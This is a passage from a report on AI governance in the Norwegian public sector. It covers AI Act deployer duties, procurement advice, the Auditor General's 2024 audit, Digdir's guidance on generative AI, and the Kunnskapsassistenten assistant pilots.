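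- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep automatic logs for at least six months. It must inform employees before using such a system at work, and inform people when a system in one of the listed areas makes or assists decisions about them.
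- **Article 27** requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems in the listed areas. The assessment describes how, how long and how often the body will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they risk, how human oversight works, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must notify the supervisory authority of the results. It can build on a DPIA where the two overlap.
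- **Article 49** requires public authorities to register themselves and their use of most such systems in an EU database. If the provider has not registered the system, Article 26 forbids them to use it.

Before a system assesses real applications for assistance, the municipality would therefore need to name the caseworkers who can overrule it, find out which applicants it could harm, and register its use. Helsedirektoratet's *Logging and incident management* already advises health organisations to prepare for the duty to keep logs.

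### The regulatory sandbox

The AI Act also requires EU countries to have a regulatory sandbox, where developers can work on a system with guidance from the authorities. Schultz's *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen* describes it as a service for providers before a system reaches the market. A municipality that only wants to buy a finished chatbot is not in the target group, but an agency developing its own system may be.

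Schultz lists several reasons to take part in the sandbox. Participants can use documentation from it in the certification process and have a kind of exemption from fines. Under the Act, this exemption depends on following the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, and participants remain liable for damage they cause. They may also be able to use personal data to develop and test certain systems in the public interest, including those meant to improve public services. This could help with Nav's problem, which was that the law seemed to allow it to use a model but not to train one. Whether a tool like Nav's would qualify depends on the Act's conditions and how Norway adapts them.

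Digdir planned to cooperate with Datatilsynet and Nkom on the Norwegian sandbox and to learn from Lithuania, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Experience with Datatilsynet's own sandbox, which opened in 2020, suggests that capacity may be a problem. The auditors found that only five central government projects had taken part. They interviewed two participating agencies, one of which was less satisfied because it never got an answer to its main question.

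### Buying a system

DFØ, the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management, advises the state on procurement in general, including how to run a competition and which contracts to use. Digdir advises on AI, but none of the four parts of its 2023 guidance is devoted to procurement. The points below come mostly from the auditors' framework and from health and municipal bodies, so they should not be cited as advice from Digdir or DFØ.

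A buyer should start with the task rather than the product. If the aim is shorter waiting times, for example, clearer web pages might achieve it without a chatbot. Helsedirektoratet's *Identify current AI systems* suggests an early dialogue with the market to learn what exists. Similarly, *Vejledning til oversigt over krav efter AI-forordningen*, from the association of Danish municipalities (KL), recommends finding out how mature the suppliers are and how they could meet the requirements. It also points out that AI's rapid development affects award criteria and contract management.

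The buyer should then ask for documentation of the data behind the model and for performance figures. Riksrevisjonen asks whether the documentation is good enough to judge if the data suits the buyer's own use. A supplier's average score cannot show this, so the buyer should also test the system on its own questions, local rules and user groups, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, and in Sami where relevant. The auditors warn that advanced models may need extensive testing and adaptation, and that specialised systems often have very few suppliers, which gives the buyer less bargaining power.

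The contract should state whether the supplier may use the public body's data to train or improve its models, how long it keeps the data, and who is the controller and who is the processor under the GDPR. It should also cover changes to the model. A supplier can replace the model behind a service without renaming the product, and the test results from the competition may then no longer apply to the system residents are using. The auditors ask for agreements on change management, logging, backup and access control, and for timely information about security or performance problems. A buyer could also demand notice before major changes, time to rerun its tests, and the option to return to the previous version.

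High switching costs are a good reason for a public body to plan how it will leave a supplier before signing the contract. Nordhagen (2026), in *Samordning er ikke konkurransevridning*, writes that these costs, a fragmented market and fast-moving technology prevent Norway's 357 municipalities and 15 counties from solving everything separately. Nordhagen represents KS Digital, which coordinates digitalisation for them and so has an interest in this view. The auditors ask whether the supplier has promised support for the system's expected lifetime, or whether the buyer has explored alternatives. The contract should also give the buyer its data, logs and settings in a usable format, and require the supplier to delete its copies. According to Uniandes, Digdir's 2023 guidance does not cover the end of a system's life, so it offers little help with this planning.

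In November 2026 KI Norge announced a partnership with Digital Norway, whose online course platform it will use. The first product is a short guide for people buying AI solutions. Ruud finds this sensible but asks whether advice reaches municipalities while they can still change a purchase, and whether any of them change their demands to suppliers. Ruud argues that if twenty municipalities are considering similar systems, one thorough investigation of a model's weakness could save the other nineteen work and a bad purchase.

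Procurement advice loses much of its value if it comes late, because buyers set their requirements before suppliers submit offers, and procurement law limits how much they can change a contract after signing it. A general guide can help anyone who reads it early enough, but a warning about a particular model is only useful if KI Norge knows who is about to buy it. A list of planned purchases might therefore be as valuable as the guide.

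### The Auditor General's 2024 audit

The 2024 audit, which covered 2018 to 2023, is the broadest review of how central government agencies used AI before KI Norge existed. The auditors surveyed around 200 agencies and state-owned companies, and more than 100 people in 66 of them gave details of nearly 200 systems. The auditors also closely studied four projects, at Skatteetaten, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olav's Hospital.

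Fewer than half of the agencies had experience with AI, and fewer than 20 per cent of the rest planned to adopt it. Of those with experience, 56 per cent had done only one to three projects. The auditors' broad definition of AI raised these figures. It included simple software robots, and more than half of the systems used only simple models. But the auditors left out ordinary use of ready-made tools such as ChatGPT.

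Agencies paid more attention to security and privacy than to equal treatment and explainability. More than 60 per cent of the organisational units had used written guidelines on data processing and privacy by design, but fewer than half had guidelines on testing for bias in systems that used personal data. In the four projects, the auditors found few bias tests and no analysis of whether the systems worked equally well for different groups. The project teams assumed that people were treated equally because the same calculation applied to everyone and a human made the decision. Neither prevents discrimination if caseworkers rely on a model that is less accurate for one group.

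The auditors also criticised coordination. The ministry had not systematically evaluated the 51 measures in the 2020 strategy and had no overview of AI use in central government. A working group with members from the ministries had existed since 2018 but mostly exchanged information. The auditors called the ministry's efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three levels of criticism, and recommended better shared infrastructure, a more unified interpretation of the law, and practical guidance on ethical principles. The National Audit Office of Norway had no further remarks on the minister's reply of 7 August 2024, which is appended to the audit.

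Since then, the Norwegian government has made AI a priority area in its digitalisation strategy, and public bodies can now ask KI Norge for help. These changes address the need for guidance more directly than they do the problems with data, infrastructure and unclear legislation. The audit's figures are too old to describe current use, because they mostly predate the spread of generative AI in public offices. A new audit would have to count the ready-made tools that the old one left out and examine whether agencies now test for bias as routinely as for security.

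## Using generative AI in daily work

The Auditor General's 2024 audit left out ready-made tools such as ChatGPT, but a public employee can start using one in a minute, without a project or a purchase. Digdir advises employers against banning these tools, though a ban would be the simplest response. Digdir's *Erfaringsrapport Kunnskapsassistenten og Innovasjon* (2025), a report on an AI tool the agency was building for state employees, later gave a practical reason. Employees who have a secure tool at work are less likely to turn to outside services with weaker security. A ban also rules out uses that carry little risk, such as shortening a text that is already public.

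Digdir prefers that employees understand the generative AI tools they use. Employees who know that a language model writes a likely continuation of its input can see why a fluent answer may still be wrong. If they also know that the text they enter may end up on a company's servers, they have a good reason to leave out a resident's name.

### The advice under its five headings

Most of the rules below come from Osberg's draft of 6 June 2023. Digdir moved the advice to its own website within a month and adjusted several points after comments, so a public body should check the current page before quoting these rules as Digdir's position.

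The strictest general rule concerns prompts, the instructions an employee gives the tool. Unless they have a sufficient legal basis, employees should not enter personal data, confidential or classified information, security-sensitive information, or material that others hold rights to. Osberg starts by assuming that the company behind the tool receives the whole prompt, stores it and uses it for further training, though the company's terms may show more precisely what happens to the data.

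For example, an employee could ask a chatbot to simplify a public notice about roadworks, but not a letter about a named child's special education. Deleting the name would not always be enough, because the school, age and diagnosis together may identify the child.

The general advice also covers training and risk assessment, and calls for particular care when residents will use the tool themselves. The public body should always run a pilot first and make sure residents understand they are dealing with AI.

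Osberg encourages employees to use language models to shorten or summarise existing documents, or to rewrite dense passages in plain language. Osberg is more cautious about using them to look things up, because the models learn the structure of language and the facts they pick up along the way are "a bonus". Many models in 2023 also lacked information from after their training. Web search has reduced that problem, but Digdir points out that general chatbots often rely on websites of varying quality.

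Employees must always check the result, because they are the sender and are responsible for the content. Osberg also recommends tools that detect plagiarism, and notes that a model's answers may reflect its developers' values rather than those of Norwegian society. Plagiarism tools don't catch errors such as a wrong appeal deadline, so employees also need to compare the text with the original source.

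The draft treats a written prompt for an image as less of a problem than an uploaded picture, which copyright usually protects. Before uploading a picture, employees need the right both to send it to the service and to adapt it. Rights to the generated image are uncertain. Employees should tell recipients that an image is AI-generated, especially if it looks realistic, and should add alternative text to images on websites for people who cannot see them. The prompt is a good starting point for that text.

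An AI tool built into a code editor may read code continuously, not only when the programmer asks it something, so programmers should keep passwords, API keys and other secrets away from it. When they submit AI-assisted code for review, they should say that AI helped to write it and name the model. Osberg cites Stanford research in which developers with AI assistance wrote less secure code but were more confident in it, while those who used the tools critically produced fewer vulnerabilities. These findings are too old to show how secure code from current tools is, but overconfidence is still a good reason to review code carefully.

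The fifth heading, fine-tuning of existing models, was added after the draft. Schultz's slides list it but give no concrete rules. A public body that wants to fine-tune a model on its case files still has to solve the problem Nav faced with training.

### Openness about AI-written text

The 2023 draft has a rule on openness about images and code but no similar rule for text. A forum user asked whether Digdir had considered a standard for labelling AI-generated text, and whether text from Google Translate would also need a label. Digdir replied that it knew of no general guidelines, but pointed to the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act and expected standards or common practice to follow. It added that a label may disappear when someone reuses the text.

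Digdir's *Kunnskapsassistenten*, an undated report on a later pilot of its AI tool, sets a useful example by including a declaration of how the project group used AI. The group used it to summarise meetings, extract findings from users' diaries, make prototypes and work on the text, and people checked everything before including it. The declaration is more informative than a label saying only "made with AI", because readers can see which parts of the work to question.

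### What changed after the draft

The best-documented change concerns copyright. A forum user who had generated about 12,000 images with Midjourney objected to the draft's caution about uploading pictures, arguing that such services use them to create new works rather than copies. Osberg compared this to someone with a photographic memory who visits an exhibition, then goes home and earns money from variations on the pictures, and said the original artist may well have an interest worth protecting. Another participant argued that adapting a protected work still requires the artist's consent, and that it was unsettled whether AI-generated images could have copyright.

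By 13 July 2023, Digdir planned to focus on what the tools produce and how public bodies use it. Foreign companies train the large models, so Norwegian bodies have little influence over the training material. They also cannot realistically check every text an employee pastes into a chatbot, but they can have clear routines for preventing plagiarism in what they publish. This focus makes the advice easier to follow but does not settle whether an employee may upload someone else's picture, so the draft's questions about permission are still worth asking.

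Digdir also planned changes for tools bought under contract. Schultz lists "Enterprise" among them, a word that usually refers to business versions of software. The draft's assumption that the supplier trains on every prompt may not hold for these tools, because the contract can forbid such training. But a contract does not give the public body a legal basis or remove a duty of confidentiality. An assistant connected to internal files can also expose old mistakes in access settings, such as a personnel folder that everyone in the organisation can open.

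KI Norge's description of its portal includes no rules on prompts, copyright or business tools, so it is unclear how much of this is in the current guidance.

It is also unclear whether the current guides cover AI agents, which can plan a task and carry out several steps on a user's behalf. The June 2023 draft has no advice on agents, none of Schultz's five headings is about them, and KI Norge's description does not mention them. A forum participant asked whether the guidance should distinguish between agents and AI in general.

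Advice for chatbots may not be enough for agents. Employees can follow the rule to check a chatbot's text before sending it, but an agent with access to email or a case system could send a letter or change a record before anyone has checked it. A public body that wants to try an agent could start by letting it prepare drafts, without permission to send or save anything, and keep a log of each step.

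### The expert group's guide to AI assistants

In June 2025 an expert group led by Jon Atle Gulla, a professor at NTNU, published *KI-assistenter i arbeidslivet*, a practical guide to AI assistants at work. The group wrote it for the ministry. It is not part of Digdir's guidance, although Digdir cites it. The guide takes an organisation through five questions:

1. Why use AI, and for what purpose?
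2. How should the organisation prepare and divide responsibility?
3. What does the law allow?
4. Which technical set-up is suitable?
5. How can the organisation control quality, run the assistant and extend its use?

The guide also distinguishes three levels of use, from open cloud services to assistants built for specific purposes. An organisation that lets staff use an open chatbot mainly needs rules and training, while one that builds its own assistant must also choose sources, control access and maintain the system.

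Digdir takes two practical points from the guide. The first is to write prompts that give the assistant a role, a task, the context and the format of the answer. For example, an adviser might ask it to act as an editor, shorten a public report for a busy minister, concentrate on costs and answer in five points. The second is that enthusiastic early users can help colleagues get started.

Digdir's 2023 draft advice and the expert group's guide differ mainly in who can use them and when. The draft is for the public sector and gives employees rules for particular kinds of content. The guide is for Norwegian organisations more broadly and covers the introduction of an assistant step by step, from its purpose to daily operation. A manager planning to introduce an assistant will probably get more help from the guide, while an employee who wants to upload a picture or submit code will find more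 direct answers in the draft.

The expert group deliberately excluded complex agents and systems that make decisions independently from the guide. NTNU's *AI Guide Ready for Use* quotes Gulla as explaining that "those with expertise in such systems don't need a guide". This was a reasonable limit in 2025, but it helps less now that ordinary employees can use agents without that expertise.

### Kunnskapsassistenten, Digdir's own assistant

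Digdir has also tested generative AI in its own field. In 2024 the ministry asked it to build knowledge about innovation in the public sector, which involves reading many annual reports and allocation letters. Ministries use allocation letters to set out agencies' budgets and goals. A start-up helped Digdir analyse these documents with AI. The results matched earlier surveys well, but the team found it difficult to check the model's work. It therefore built a simple chat tool that let people ask questions about the documents, and developed this into Kunnskapsassistenten, "the knowledge assistant".

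The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer. The documents come from Kudos, a database of state documents run by DFØ. The system extracts the text, divides it into passages and stores a numerical representation of each passage's meaning. When a user asks a question, it searches for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which in 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The answer includes references and extracts so the user can check it. This design addresses Osberg's concern about using chatbots to look things up, though the model can still misread a passage or miss an important one.

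Digdir ran the assistant in a private area of Microsoft's cloud, in data centres in Norway and the EU, under a contract that prevented the use of its data for training. It had imported about 5,000 of the nearly 40,000 documents in Kudos. The sources were public, but users could type sensitive information into their questions.

Thirty people from ministries and other state bodies tested the assistant from April to June 2025. One of them, at the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, used it to describe major digitalisation projects in the justice sector. The user checked the sources, added information and kept much of the generated text. The user found that the work went faster and turned out better.

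Other tasks were too large. One request would have required the assistant to assess more than 1,100 documents and produce a complete overview, but the model could handle only a few dozen passages at a time. An incomplete answer can be hard to spot, because every passage it cites may be correct. For example, a ministry that asks how many agencies have followed an instruction could get the wrong number if the answer leaves some agencies out.

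Eleven testers answered a short survey. They rated their likelihood of using a finished version at 4.82 out of 5 on average, and most said the assistant did not invent information. The rating shows enthusiasm among a small group for a product that did not yet exist, and the answers about invented information are impressions rather than a count of errors. Digdir says the pilot showed that the tool saved time, but its report gives no measurements of time spent with and without it.

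In October 2025 Digdir concluded that learning had been the greatest benefit so far. The assistant worked best for exploring a subject and challenging the user's thinking, and less well for producing finished overviews. Digdir wanted it to have more sources, more active guidance for users and a safe way for them to work with their own documents. It also planned to explore agents for larger analyses. It recommended that state bodies publish reports with clear headings and machine-readable text, which would help any similar tool.

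Money and ownership were harder problems. Digdir proposed developing the assistant further with the ministry, DFØ, universities and DIO, the ministries' digitalisation organisation. It had not found a private company interested in taking part and considered the lack of an owner one of the biggest obstacles.

A second pilot with DIO in autumn 2025 had less positive results for everyday use. The team collected 88 diary entries, interviewed eight users and tested ways of displaying documents with three users. Digdir reports that most participants tried out functions rather than using the assistant in real casework. They liked it for getting an overview and finding documents, but its accuracy varied, it lost track of earlier messages, and the same question could get different answers. The extra checking took up part of the time they saved. One user said the assistant sometimes missed basic things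 that other AI tools got right.

Users also trusted the assistant partly because it came from the state. One said they knew they could use it because it came from Digdir. That may be a sensible reason to trust its data security, but it is not evidence that its answers are correct. Digdir found that the assistant worked best for people who already knew the subject, since they could spot its mistakes. New employees may benefit most from a quick introduction to a field, but they are also the least able to notice when the assistant is wrong. A manager could let them use the tool to find documents and have an experienced colleague check their conclusions.

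In the second pilot, the strict rule on prompts also prevented many users from getting the help they needed with internal documents. At a workshop in November 2025, participants discussed connecting the assistant to document systems that already control access. They concluded that each public body would remain responsible for its own data, and that a lack of safe alternatives could lead to riskier use elsewhere. Some users also wanted help comparing applications with the criteria for grants. Digdir warned that assessing applications could count as high-risk under the AI Act and would need separate examination.

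Digdir's work on agents stayed at an early stage. The team built a version that could plan a search, look for information in several rounds and check its own results. It performed better in internal tests, but the team neither finished it nor tried it with outside users. The tests covered finding and analysing documents, so they provide little evidence on whether an agent can safely act in a case system. When Digdir published the report, nobody had decided whether the work on Kunnskapsassistenten would continue.

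### How far the advice reaches

Rambøll and Comte Bureau's *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025), a study for the ministry delivered on 18 June 2025, examines how technology, people and organisation interact when state bodies adopt generative AI. According to Digdir's summary, around 70 per cent of state bodies had adopted it, with little effect on most people's working day. A body can count as a user even if only a handful of its employees have tried a chatbot.

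Rambøll and Comte Bureau found that use often stays low when the tools have little connection to employees' tasks. Employees then have to work out alone what to do with them and use them only sporadically. Employees from several bodies also wanted more training. Rambøll is a consultancy and may benefit if public bodies decide they need more help, but Digdir had similar experiences in its first pilot. Testers with little knowledge of AI often expected a complete report from a single question, while more experienced ones knew this was unlikely to work.

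General rules need local examples. A municipality could apply Digdir's advice on text by showing its planning department which documents staff may summarise, which tool to use and who checks the result. Digdir also recommends involving the majority of employees and the sceptics, since a pilot with only enthusiasts will not show what other employees need.

Rambøll's later survey, *IT i praksis 2026* (2026), found that three in ten public and private organisations do not use AI. This cannot be compared directly with the 2025 figure, which covered only generative AI in state bodies. Neither figure shows how many employees have read Digdir's advice or follow it. To find out, KI Norge could ask a sample of employees what they may enter into a chatbot and compare the answers with their employer's rules.

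Rambøll also found that residents still have rather low trust in AI, particularly in public services. Some may therefore prefer to avoid a chatbot once they know they are using one. A public body that follows Digdir's advice to tell residents this should also make it easy to reach a person.
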